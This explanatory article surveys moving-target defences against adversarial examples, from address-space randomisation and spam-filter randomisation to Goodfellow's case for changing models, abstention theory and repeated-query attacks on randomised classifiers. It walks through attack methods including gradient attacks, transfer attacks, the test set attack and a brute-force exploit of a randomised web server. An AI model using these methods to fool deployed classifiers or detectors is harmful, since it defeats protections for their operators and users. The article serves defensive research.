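# Moving-target defences against adversarial examples: does continual change make a model harder to fool?

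## What are adversarial examples and moving-target defences?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. A moving-target defence keeps changing the system under attack, so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. The idea comes from computer security, where defenders rearrange programs and networks to disrupt attacks prepared in advance. Researchers have since applied it to spam filters, image classifiers, malware detectors and language models by varying the model, its settings or its inputs.

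### Adversarial examples

A classifier that reads road signs from a car's camera turns an image x, a list of pixel brightnesses, into a score for each type of sign and picks the type with the highest score. An attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a set of small changes to the pixels, that makes the classifier mislabel x + δ while a person still sees the same sign. Researchers define "small" with a perturbation limit ε. In a common version, no pixel may change by more than ε, so |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, a pixel at 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Other versions limit the overall size of the change or the number of pixels altered. A claim of robustness means little without its limit, because a large enough limit would let the attacker replace the sign with a different one.

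Changes to malware must be limited in a different way, because a program with arbitrarily altered bytes will usually crash. *Towards moving target defense for IoT malware detection* (Ryan, Kurlandski and Mathews, 2026) describes how attackers first choose a set of changes that leave the program able to run and finish its task. Early attackers inserted system calls that have no effect, or added data at the end of the file. Later ones altered the program's control-flow graph, the map of which block of code can follow which. If the attack works, the detector classifies the file as harmless, even though it does the same damage as before.

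Experimenters report either robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, or the fooling rate, the share of attacked inputs it misclassifies.

### How attackers find them

An attacker who knows the model's parameters can carry out a white-box attack, which uses the model's gradients. The gradient shows, for every pixel at once, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the model's error. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack of this type, repeats a short loop:

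1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the perturbation limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss L, the number that measures how wrong the model's answer is for the true label y.
3. Move every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss: x ← x + α · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).
4. Pull back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, then return to step 2.

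The older fast gradient sign method takes one large step instead of many small ones. Neither method transfers easily to malware, which can only be changed in whole units, such as an added call. Ryan and colleagues note that attackers on malware classifiers often use search methods that need no gradient.

In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, a query attack can estimate the gradient one pixel at a time, by brightening the pixel by h and dividing the change in the score by h. If the model returns only labels, the attacker can find the boundary between two labels by trial and error. Both methods take many queries and rely on comparing outputs from the same model, so a defence that changes the model between queries makes the comparison unreliable.

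Transfer attacks avoid the queries. The attacker trains a substitute model, ideally on the same data as the target, makes adversarial examples for it with a white-box attack, and sends them to the target. Many of them work, an effect called transfer, because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. Transfer is a problem for a moving-target defence because an attack that doesn't depend on the details of one version may work almost as well on its replacement.

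### Why the attacker must be allowed to adapt

Many defences against adversarial examples looked strong until someone attacked them more carefully. According to Ryan and colleagues, a stronger gradient attack published by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner in 2017 broke most existing defences. Researchers therefore judge a defence by adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of how the defence works. The same standard applies to static defences such as adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs, which is one reason to look for alternatives.

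The usual assumption for a moving-target defence resembles the one in cryptography, where the method is public and only the key is secret. The attacker knows how the defender makes the models, the probabilities with which it picks among them, and the schedule for replacing them, but not the results of random draws, such as which model will answer the next query. Under this assumption, a defence that works only while nobody knows that it changes does not count as effective. The number of attempts also matters, because a persistent attacker, who may try again after a failure, can succeed even when a single attempt would probably fail.

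### Origins in computer security

Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, trace the roots of moving-target defence to fault-tolerance research of the 1970s. One technique was n-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program so that a fault in one version is unlikely to recur in the others.

The best-known example is address-space layout randomisation. To exploit a memory bug, an attacker often needs to know where certain code or data is in memory. If every copy of a program uses the same layout, one attack works everywhere. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin give the example of the Slammer worm, which infected 75,000 database servers using the same code on each. The PaX project, which published a patch for the Linux kernel in 2001, has the system choose a random layout each time a program starts. According to its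 design document, the aim is for a whole class of attacks to fail with a calculable probability, and for the failures to be noticeable, since a wrong guess will most likely crash the program. On the 32-bit PCs of the time, 16 random bits set the position of the shared libraries, giving 65,536 possibilities. The layout does not change while the program runs, which is a weakness against attackers who can keep guessing. *Moving Target Techniques* (Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer, 2016) reports that most modern operating systems nevertheless adopted the technique, including Linux, Windows, Android and iOS.

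The general doctrine of moving-target defence took shape in the "National Cyber Leap Year", which the US government began in October 2008 and ran through NITRD, the body that coordinates federal research in computing. NITRD received 238 proposals from the technical community and sorted them into five themes, one of which was moving-target defence, with the motto "attacks only work once if at all". Participants discussed the themes at a summit in Arlington, Virginia, in August 2009. NITRD's *National Cyber Leap Year Program Development Framework* argues on economic grounds that attackers can justify investing heavily in an attack because their targets will look the same for a long time, and that unpredictable targets would force them to do fresh reconnaissance for every break-in.

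NITRD's *National Cyber Leap Year Summit 2009 Co-Chairs' Report* (2009) divides any such defence into a "space to move", the set of configurations the system can take, and a "mechanism to move" among them. It adds that identical spare copies are useless as a space to move because they share the same weaknesses, so the copies have to differ in the places where attacks strike. This condition matters a great deal for machine learning. Classifiers fail to meet it to the extent that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example made to fool one classifier also fools another.

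Anup Ghosh, one of the summit's co-chairs for this theme, also co-edited *Moving Target Defense* (Jajodia, Ghosh and colleagues, 2011), a collection published two years later. In one of its chapters, *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011) describe the hope that, because an attack takes time to build, the system will have changed by the time the attack is ready. They call the idea appealing but argue that its actual benefits are often much smaller than one would expect.

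### First uses in machine learning

Machine learning researchers applied the idea early to spam filtering. In *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (2008), Biggio, Fumera and Roli used a small calculation to show how uncertainty can deter an attacker. Suppose a spammer gains 5 by getting a message past the filter, and the defender uses one of two filters with equal probability. Disguising the message well enough to pass the lenient filter costs 3, and well enough to pass both costs 6. A spammer who knows the lenient filter is in use gains 5 − 3 = 2 by disguising the message. A spammer who doesn't know which filter is in use expects ½ × 5 − 3 = −0.5 from the lighter disguise and 5 − 6 = −1 from the heavier one. The best choice is then to send the message undisguised, and the filter catches it.

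They then tested the idea on SpamAssassin, a widely used filter that adds up the scores of hundreds of rules. They computed 100 different sets of weights for the rules and let the defender pick one at random. The simulated spammer knew all 100 sets and their probabilities but not which set was picked, which is already the modern assumption about what an attacker knows. Without any attack, the filter missed 0.97% of spam on average. It missed 19.55% when the spammer knew which weights were in use and 11.21% when the spammer had to guess.

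So the secret draw prevented almost half of the misses. Biggio and colleagues made the attack easier by letting the spammer lower any rule's score directly, at a cost equal to the reduction, instead of rewriting real e-mails. They also made it harder by allowing the spammer only one move and no chance to probe the filter first. The secret draw deters the spammer only if the thorough disguise costs enough. Had it cost 4 instead of 6 in the two-filter example, the spammer would have used it and beaten whichever filter was in use.

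Five years later, Colbaugh and Glass (2013), in *Moving target defense for adaptive adversaries*, used the security researchers' name for a similar scheme. Slides by Colbaugh, Glass and Zage (2013), *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense*, describe how it works. The defender splits the input features at random into subsets, trains one classifier on each, and switches among the classifiers over time. The slides also state a theorem that switching uniformly at random is the best policy if the attacker adapts well or the classifiers are all equally good, and that it stays nearly optimal as those conditions loosen. In Colbaugh and Glass's tests on two security tasks, the moving defence outperformed standard static methods. Ian Goodfellow later argued more broadly that models should keep changing after deployment.

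### What, how and when to move

Cho and colleagues describe three choices in designing such a defence: what to move, how to move it and when to move it. A network defence may change an internet address, a port number or an operating system. A machine-learning defence may change the model's weights, its architecture, the features it uses, how inputs are preprocessed, or the instructions given to a language model. There should be too many possible values for an attacker to try them all.

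Cho and colleagues divide the ways of moving into shuffling (rearranging or randomising settings), diversity (different implementations of the same function) and redundancy (several replicas of a component). The categories overlap, and shuffling among near-identical components gains little. A defence can also vary between machines instead of over time. Okhravi and colleagues give the example of a compiler that produces a different version of a program for each machine. These versions need not change afterwards. This approach may be more useful for malware detectors on household devices, since an attacker can buy one device, take it apart at leisure and use the findings against every device that runs the same model.

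A proactive defence moves on a schedule, at fixed or random intervals, whether or not anyone is attacking. A reactive defence moves on an alert, so it depends on detecting the attack. A hybrid moves on an alert or after a set time, whichever comes first. When to move is largely a trade-off, because long intervals give the attacker time to study the system and break in, while short ones waste resources and can interrupt the service. Timing varies widely in machine learning. Ryan and colleagues describe a road-sign system, DeepMTD, that needs about 45 minutes to produce 20 new models and might do so while the car is charging. They also describe a successor, Sardino, that generates new models in milliseconds between camera frames. A third system, Morphence, replaces all its models after answering a set number of inputs, called a query budget.

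### Four kinds of change

The term "moving target" covers mechanisms that pose quite different problems for an attacker, and experiments on them have had mixed results.

Some defences change each input at random, drawing the changes from a fixed distribution. An image classifier might add random noise to each picture, or resize it by a random amount, before classifying it. The same picture can then get different labels on different tries. But because the distribution does not change, whatever an attacker learns about the system's average behaviour stays true, and the natural attack is to look for inputs that fool the system on average.

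Switching within a pool means that the defender builds a set of models in advance and picks one for each answer or each day. Both of the early spam defences work this way. An attacker who finds one perturbation that fools every model in the pool beats the defence regardless of the schedule, and an attacker who can fool only one model may just have to wait until it is in use. Ryan and colleagues call this approach "Naive MTD" and argue that it is too weak for malware detection because a sophisticated attacker can eventually profile the whole pool. They base this on a literature review and ran no attacks themselves.

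Renewal replaces the models in the pool with newly made ones. Ryan and colleagues call it "Full MTD", and among 122 papers of interest they found only four that do it while the system is running. Renewal makes a stolen or reconstructed model out of date, which switching cannot do. However, the new models may share the old ones' training data, architecture and method for introducing differences. An attacker who knows the method can make private copies and practise on them, and renewal then helps only to the extent that attacks on the copies fail to transfer to the models in the pool.

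A defence may also react to the inputs it receives, for instance by retraining on them or by changing its behaviour after a suspicious run of queries. Morphence's query budget does not react in this sense, because it depends only on the number of inputs and not on their content. MTDroid, a detector for Android malware, comes closer because it retrains its models after a series of queries or too many failures, and adds newly received samples to the training data. In principle, such a system can learn from the attack in progress. In practice, Ryan and colleagues point out, a detector in live use cannot count the malware it missed and has no correct labels for the new samples. Reacting to inputs also gives the attacker some control over the defence, since the attacker's inputs influence how it changes.

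## Why should a changing model be harder to exploit than a fixed one?

An attacker who finds one input that a fixed model gets wrong can send it repeatedly and succeed every time. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, built a general case for moving-target defences on this observation. The article illustrates its argument with toy examples but reports no experiments and tests no realistic defence, so the argument's strength depends on some simple arithmetic and on how closely the toy attacks resemble real ones.

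### One mistake, repeated

Machine-learning researchers usually assume that test inputs are independent and identically distributed, meaning that no input depends on the others and every input comes from the same source as the training data. Work on adversarial examples mostly drops the assumption of identical distribution, since the attacker sends altered images that the source would not have produced, but it keeps the assumption of independence. In the standard test, researchers draw images at random, let the attacker alter each one within the perturbation limit, and report the average result.

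If a model has 99% robust accuracy on such a test, an attacker who tries 100 inputs can expect to find one error, as Goodfellow pointed out in a talk, *The case for dynamic defenses against adversarial examples* (2019). The attacker can then send only that input, so the model's accuracy on the attacker's inputs is zero from then on.

An attacker can keep exploiting the same mistake because developers freeze a model's parameters before they deploy it. They have good reason to do this, since they can test a frozen model thoroughly, whereas further training can ruin a model, and nobody can yet verify in advance that a training method will keep producing good updates. Goodfellow accepts this but still concludes that developers have to stop freezing their models.

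How much an attacker gains from repeated attempts depends on the consequences of failing. Suppose a guard photographs visitors at the entrance to a secure building and a face-recognition system checks them against a list. An attacker who tries one pair of patterned glasses after another will probably be arrested before finding a pair that works. But if the system is on sale, the attacker can buy a copy and test glasses at home. A propagandist trying to fool a detector of faked images risks almost nothing by failing. They can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts, then widely spread one that passes. The detector's approval would even make the fake more credible.

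### The test set attack

In the simplest attack of this type, the attacker sends unaltered test images until the model mislabels one, then sends that image for the rest of the session. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls this the test set attack.

Let r be the model's error rate on natural inputs and m the number of inputs the attacker may send. The first mistake takes 1/r tries on average, and every later input is a mistake too, so the error rate under attack is roughly

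(m − 1/r) / m.

Goodfellow uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. A classifier with r = 0.02 makes its first mistake after about 50 images and gets nearly all of the other 9,950 wrong, for an error rate of about 99.5%. For any r above zero, the error rate approaches 100% as m grows.

By the same formula, holding the error to 5% over 10,000 inputs would take an r of roughly 0.0001. But the formula assumes every attacker has average luck, so it understates the expected error. An attacker who finds a mistake early gains thousands of errors, and no attacker can score below zero to offset that. With luck included, the expected error at r = 0.0001 is about 37%, and holding it to 5% takes an r near 0.00001.

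| Natural error rate r | Average tries to first mistake | Expected error over 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 99.5% |
| 0.005 | 200 | 98% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 5% |

The second row roughly matches a strong image classifier in 2020, when the largest model in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reached 99.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The bottom rows may be unattainable for any classifier. Some images are so ambiguous that even the best possible classifier would make mistakes, and Goodfellow expects its error rate to be well above 0.0001 for many tasks. Such a low rate would also be hard to confirm, because test sets contain wrong labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that on average at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong across ten widely used test sets.

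Adversarial training doesn't help here, since it generally leaves r unchanged or raises it. The attacker can also raise r by starting from adversarial examples made on a substitute model instead of natural images.

The attack is weaker when the attacker needs one particular wrong answer. Goodfellow's rough estimate divides r by the number of classes, so the CIFAR-10 attacker would need about 500 tries instead of 50. In speech recognition, where the output can be any sentence, waiting for a particular mistake would be hopeless even against an undefended model.

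### Why a fixed random model does not escape

If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, an attacker can reuse any input that fools it, and making the answers random does not necessarily prevent this. Suppose the model draws its answer from a probability distribution that depends on the input and never changes. An attacker may find an altered stop sign for which the model answers "stop" 40% of the time, "yield" 45% and "speed limit" 15%. Each time the attacker sends this sign, the model has a 60% chance of getting it wrong.

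The general rule holds because probabilities add up to one. If the true class is not the most likely output, some other class is at least as likely, so the true class can have at most half the probability. Repeating the input then gives an error rate of at least 50%. The rate is exactly 50% only when the true class ties with one other class and no third class has any probability.

Randomness makes the attacker's job harder. One wrong answer no longer proves that an input will fool the model reliably, so the attacker has to send each candidate several times and count the errors. The attacker must also choose between exploiting an input that works 60% of the time and searching for a better one. In his talk, Goodfellow rated random models the best of the fixed defences against this attack, though still far from good enough.

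Like a noisy classifier, a system that switches between models in a fixed pool, with fixed probabilities, gives each input a fixed distribution of answers. For Goodfellow's purposes it is therefore a fixed model and "a sitting duck", even though it keeps switching models.

A fixed rule that lets the model abstain, meaning that it declines to answer, lowers r by turning some mistakes into refusals, but the attacker can still look for a mistake that the rule misses. Only a model that abstains on nearly everything is likely to bring r to zero. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) set up a contest in which a single confident error was enough to break a defence. Entrants built models that either labelled clear pictures as a bird or a bicycle, or abstained.

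### The memorisation defence

Goodfellow gives a deliberately crude example of a model that changes: a classifier that stores every input it receives and abstains whenever one is repeated. An attacker who keeps sending new images succeeds at the natural rate r, and if the attacker repeats a known mistake, the classifier abstains. On CIFAR-10, the error rate the attacker causes falls from 99.5% to at most 2%.

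If the classifier isn't allowed to abstain, it can answer a repeated input with a random class. With ten classes, that answer is wrong 90% of the time, so the defence does little against an attacker who wants any error, but an attacker who wants one particular error gets it only 10% of the time.

The defence can harm honest users when they send the same thing. The same newsletter may reach thousands of people whose mail programs all query one spam filter, and the filter would abstain on every copy after the first. If it treats abstentions as spam, as Goodfellow suggests a filter might, the later recipients would not see the newsletter. An attacker could even block every genuine copy by submitting the newsletter first. Standard test sets contain almost no repeats, so a benchmark would show no loss of accuracy and would not reveal the defence's main drawback.

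Attackers can easily respond by adding a little noise so that no two copies match exactly. The defender can then reject near matches, but risks rejecting more legitimate inputs as the definition of "near" widens. Goodfellow does not analyse this exchange of attacks and defences. Later researchers built detectors of repeated queries that work on the same principle.

The memorisation defence protects only against an attacker who can find only a few different mistakes, because an attacker with many never has to repeat one. A white-box attacker can test inputs on a private copy of the model, collect m distinct mistakes, and send each one once. The memory never finds a match, so the error rate is 100%. At r = 0.02, collecting 10,000 natural mistakes takes about 500,000 images, but gradient attacks would produce mistakes much faster. A black-box attacker can do something similar with a fresh transfer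 attack each time.

### Making the attacker's knowledge go out of date

A fixed model fails against white-box attacks because the attacker's private copy of it stays accurate. Goodfellow hopes for a model that updates itself so unpredictably that knowing every parameter soon stops helping an attacker, a situation he calls "white fading to black box".

The gain from changing a model depends on how many of the inputs that fooled the old version still fool the new one. Suppose an attacker has collected 10,000 inputs that fool Monday's model, and 70% of them still fool Friday's. The attacker can then cause 7,000 errors without knowing anything about the new parameters. A defence therefore has to change which inputs fool the model, as well as make its parameters unpredictable. Morphence tries to do this by regularly renewing its models.

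Every version of a changing model has to label natural inputs correctly, so its decision boundary, the line between one label and another, has to stay fairly close to the true one. Goodfellow notes that this leaves the defender little freedom for inputs near the boundary, and suggests declining to label them.

He doubts that change alone will be enough. He compares a successful defence to a logical AND, in which no component does much good unless all are present. Besides abstention, he proposes asking people to label suspicious inputs, because a memory can detect a repeated image but can't supply the correct label. He also proposes limiting each user's queries. Honest users often need only a few, while the test set attack needs about 1/r. At r = 0.02, a limit of ten queries a day would stretch the search for a mistake to about five days, which might give the model time to change, unless the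 attacker opens more accounts.

The AND comparison is plausible, but it makes the proposal hard to test, because if an experiment finds no benefit from change, a supporter can always reply that some other component was missing. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) offers a more definite standard: after attackers discover a new type of attack, the defender has to bring the error rate back below a stated level within a stated time. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, still lists defences that evolve with the attacker as an open problem and recommends testing them on a continuing stream of attacks instead of a fixed test set.

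### Lowering the error rate instead

Gilmer and colleagues had described the test set attack a year earlier and drawn a different lesson from it. They examined more than fifty papers on defences against small perturbations and found that such perturbations rarely matched what a real attacker would do. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. All the defences had some error on natural images, so all were open to the test set attack. Many had raised that error in exchange for robustness to small changes, which made their models less secure against this attack. Gilmer and colleagues recommend reducing error both on natural images and on images altered in ways that keep their content, such as rotations or noise.

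Their own experiments show how easy it can be to find a mistake. They took the best available defence for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and drew a line at a random angle across each digit. The attacker needed no knowledge of the model and found an error after a median of six queries.

Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, used his own subsection to dispute his colleagues' argument that a model which errs over a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. He thought volume was usually irrelevant, and that security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and shared between models. For example, the fast gradient sign method turns each image into a single new image. These new images have zero volume in the space of possible inputs, yet most undefended models misclassify them.

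Halving r doubles the average number of tries before the first mistake. This helps the defender at the guarded entrance, where each try risks arrest. It helps little with the detector of faked images, where the attacker risks nothing by trying, and not at all once the attacker has found a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues also cite an experiment on an artificial dataset in which an adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose test error was below one in 100 million. They use it to show that any remaining error leaves room for a strong attacker. But it also suggests that lowering the error rate, even to a level no image classifier approaches, would not be enough to stop such an attacker.

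In practice, the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a website can ban people who upload forbidden pictures and let users report the ones that get through. These measures leave the classifier fixed but make its mistakes harder to exploit repeatedly, which is part of what Goodfellow wants from a changing model.

### When updates come with correct labels

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) later proved, in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, that a classifier can withstand unlimited hostile inputs if it keeps learning and may abstain. They considered a stream of T inputs with two possible labels. Before each input, the attacker decides whether to let an ordinary one through or insert one of its choice. The classifier predicts a label or abstains, then receives the true label. Every wrong prediction counts against it, but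 an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give the best known method for the case where the defender knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. The classifier keeps track of every rule consistent with the labels so far and computes a number, Θ, that measures the remaining uncertainty. It abstains if Θ would stay large whichever label turned out to be true. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave Θ larger, so that a mistake cuts Θ to at most three quarters of its value. Θ starts no higher than (1 + β)ᵈ and never falls below 1, which means that the number of mistakes M satisfies

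M ≤ d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3).

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the possible rules can label in every combination. The defender chooses β, and the expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs is at most 2T/β. With d = 10 and β = T = 10,000, the attacker can cause at most 320 mistakes, or 3.2%, and the classifier needlessly abstains at most twice on average. Over a million inputs, again with β = T, the limit is 480 mistakes, or about 0.05%. The error rate falls towards zero as the stream gets longer, whereas a fixed classifier's error rate rises towards 100% under the test set attack.

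The limit on mistakes holds for every possible sequence of inputs, so it doesn't depend on secrecy or unpredictability and holds even against an attacker who knows the whole method. This is a stronger guarantee than Goodfellow hoped for. Each mistake brings a correct label, which also rules out wrong answers to many other inputs, whereas the memorisation defence learns from each input only that it should not answer that input again.

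The guarantee weakens when the defender doesn't know what ordinary inputs look like. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that the combined number of mistakes and needless abstentions must then grow at least in proportion to √T, even for some very simple sets of rules. Blanchard and colleagues show how to trade mistakes against needless abstentions at the best possible rate when the attacker fixes the hostile inputs in advance. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) extends guarantees of this type to arbitrary labels, adaptive attackers and some simple neural networks.

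These results are hard to apply to deployed systems. A network with millions of parameters can have a VC dimension in the millions, in which case the bound permits more mistakes than there are inputs. A more basic obstacle is getting correct labels. Blanchard and colleagues use the example of a processor that predicts which branch a program will follow and receives the correct answer moments later, but a malware detector may never receive it. Some image classifiers update themselves from incoming images without any labels, and *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes how an attacker who supplies some of those images can influence the model's answers on others.

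## How long does change hold off an attacker who keeps trying?

Against a persistent attacker, how much a defence gains by changing depends on what the attacker needs. The attacker may need only to guess one secret or fool the system once, or may need many pieces of information or a long run of successes.

### Guessing a hidden setting

Suppose a system uses one of n equally likely secret settings, and an attack works only if the attacker guesses the right one. If the setting stays the same, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess and needs (1 + 2 + … + n)/n = (n + 1)/2 tries on average. If the defender redraws the setting at random after every try, a wrong guess no longer rules anything out, so each try succeeds with probability 1/n and the attacker needs n tries on average.

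Redrawing the secret setting more than once per guess adds no protection, so change at most doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs on average. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, describe this gain as "at most 1 bit of security", because adding one random bit to the secret also doubles the number of possible settings. The gain is close to zero for the first few guesses. With 1,000 settings, an attacker who makes ten guesses has a 1% chance of finding a fixed secret and a 0.996% chance of finding a changing one. The gain is larger against an unlucky attacker. After 1,000 guesses, the attacker is certain to have found a fixed secret but has a 37% chance of having missed a changing one.

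Shacham and colleagues tested the guessing attack on the Apache web server, protected by PaX, which loaded shared libraries at one of 65,536 possible positions. They added a memory bug modelled on a real one. Each probe guessed the address of a function that makes a program pause. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the request, and the server started another with the same layout. A right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds, and from that one address the attacker could work out where everything else in the library was and take control. Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810. Changing the layout after every crash would have roughly doubled the average, to about seven minutes.

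A critic on the security mailing list Dailydave objected that this speed depended on the server accepting 150 connections at once, which other programs would not do. That is a fair objection to the 216-second figure, but a slower server would not change the factor of two. Enlarging the secret helps far more than repeatedly changing it. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 random bits available, and at about 150 probes a second, guessing a fixed 40-bit secret would take over a century on average.

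Attackers often don't need to guess the exact setting. Evans and colleagues describe how an attacker can put do-nothing instructions before the malicious code, so that a jump to any of 128 addresses works. This removes up to 7 bits from the secret. Adversarial examples that transfer between models weaken a pool of classifiers in a similar way. If one adversarial example fools 30 of 100 equally likely models, and the defender picks a model at random for each query, the attacker needs 100/30, or about 3.3, tries on average.

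### Learning a secret piece by piece

Change can gain much more than a factor of two when an attack takes many steps. Evans and colleagues compared five types of attack on randomised programs:

| Type of attack | What the attacker does | Gain from renewing the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Uses a weakness that the changes do not affect | None |
| Deputy | Gets the program itself to convert the attack to the current setting | None |
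| Guessing | Tries settings until one works | At most doubles the expected time |
| Probing | Makes the program leak the secret, then attacks | Some, if renewal is very frequent |
| Incremental | Finds the secret one piece at a time | Possibly large |

Their example of an incremental attack is a four-byte key that the attacker can check one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the search takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 probes, although there are over four billion keys. Renewing the key sends the attacker back to the first byte. If the defender renews it every m probes, the attacker has to find all four bytes within m probes. For the intervals below, the chance of doing so between two renewals is

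m(m − 1)(m − 2)(m − 3) / (24 × 256⁴).

The following figures come from this model, with the attacker making 150 probes a second, roughly the rate in the Apache attack.

| Renewal | Chance of success within 1,024 probes | Time until success is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 5 seconds |
| Every 100 probes | 0.9% | 28 minutes |
| Every 50 probes | 0.1% | 4 hours |
| Every 25 probes | 0.01% | 1.5 days |
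| Every 4 probes | 0.000006% | 8 years |

Halving the interval between renewals from 100 probes to 50, or from 50 to 25, makes the attack take eight or nine times as long. Evans and colleagues still consider renewal every 50 or 100 probes ineffective, because a persistent attacker soon passes a 90% chance of success. They also cite a system that changed its keys every 100 milliseconds and ran 14% slower on average. At 150 probes a second, an attacker would send 15 probes between renewals, but one with ten times as many connections would send 150. The defender therefore has to measure the interval in probes as well as in seconds.

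A query attack on a classifier is also incremental, since each answer reveals a little about the gradient or the boundary between two labels. A new key makes every byte of the old one useless, but a gradient estimated on the old model may still be roughly right for a similar new one. The table therefore overstates the protection offered by a defence whose successive models resemble each other.

### When one success is enough

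Randomness can make a classifier easier to fool when the attacker needs only one success. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If tries are independent and the classifier labels an image correctly with probability p on each one, it gets all N tries right with probability pᴺ.

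Suppose a random classifier mislabels each altered image 10% of the time. An attacker who submits the same image twenty times gets at least one error with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A deterministic classifier that mislabels 10% of altered images is equally accurate on a single try, but it gives the same answer every time. After twenty identical tries it has still failed on only 10% of the images, so the attacker has to try different images to do better.

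Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They made a deterministic version by resetting the random number generator before each prediction, so the noise was always the same. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. As the attacker submitted each image more times, the random version's robust accuracy fell below that of the deterministic version, which stayed constant. This happened at every vote size, including the 100 copies that the defence's inventors used.

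Larger votes protect some images more than others. With two classes, a vote of 100 noisy copies is almost never wrong if copies get the right label 70% of the time, but it is wrong more than a third of the time if they get it only 52% of the time. Retrying an attack therefore works mainly on images near a decision boundary.

If a defence is deterministic, an attacker who knows the seed can design an attack for exactly the noise the classifier will use. In Lucas and colleagues' tests, this made little difference to smoothing once the vote included about five copies, and almost none to a defence that adds noise and then adjusts the image towards what an energy-based model scores as typical. But a fixed seed removes smoothing's mathematical guarantee against small perturbations, because the proof requires fresh random noise.

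The evidence is less clear for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. Lucas and colleagues measured 67% robust accuracy with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when alternating between two, and 88% with fully random noise, which alternating among three patterns matched. They concluded that most of the robustness came from removing the noise rather than from the randomness.

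Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that randomness mattered much more. When they used the same random draws in the attack and the test, robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The attacks differed, which may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and Wei also fixed the random draws made during noise removal, a stage that Lucas and colleagues describe as deterministic. Fixing the seed in a defence like this stops an attacker from gaining by repeating the attack, but it may make the first try much more likely to work.

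A direct measurement suggests that repeated tries may be about as serious a weakness as a known seed. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues submitted each adversarial image to DiffPure ten times. DiffPure classified 42.5% of the images correctly on an average try, but only 22.7% correctly all ten times. This is close to Liu and Wei's 23.7% for a known seed, though the attacks and classifiers differed.

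If every image had a 42.5% chance of surviving each try, only about 0.02% would survive ten. The actual figure is much higher because some images nearly always survive and others nearly always fail, so pᴺ has to be calculated separately for each image. Wang and colleagues also found that DiffPure labelled 91.0% of unaltered images correctly on an average try, but only 76.6% correctly ten times in a row. An attacker could therefore get an error on almost a quarter of ordinary photographs by submitting each one up to ten times.

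Randomness also makes a defence harder to test. Lucas and colleagues proposed a check that works only on deterministic models, which give the same answer each time. It searches a small slice of the possible perturbations point by point, then compares the results with those of a gradient attack in the same slice. On a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, the point-by-point search found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable. One run of the gradient attack found 63%, compared with 92% on an undefended model. The defence had mainly made adversarial examples harder to find.

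Testing a random defence with only one try per image can also overstate or understate its robustness. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports that such results vary widely, and that retesting saved examples from an earlier attack gave substantially higher robust accuracy than the original test.

### When the attacker needs many successes or pays for failures

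A car's software may ignore one misread video frame, so an attacker may need the classifier to misread the same sign many times in a row. With the 10% error rates from before, the random classifier misreads a given image three times in a row with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. For the deterministic classifier, the probability is still 10%, because it gives the same answer every time it sees the same image.

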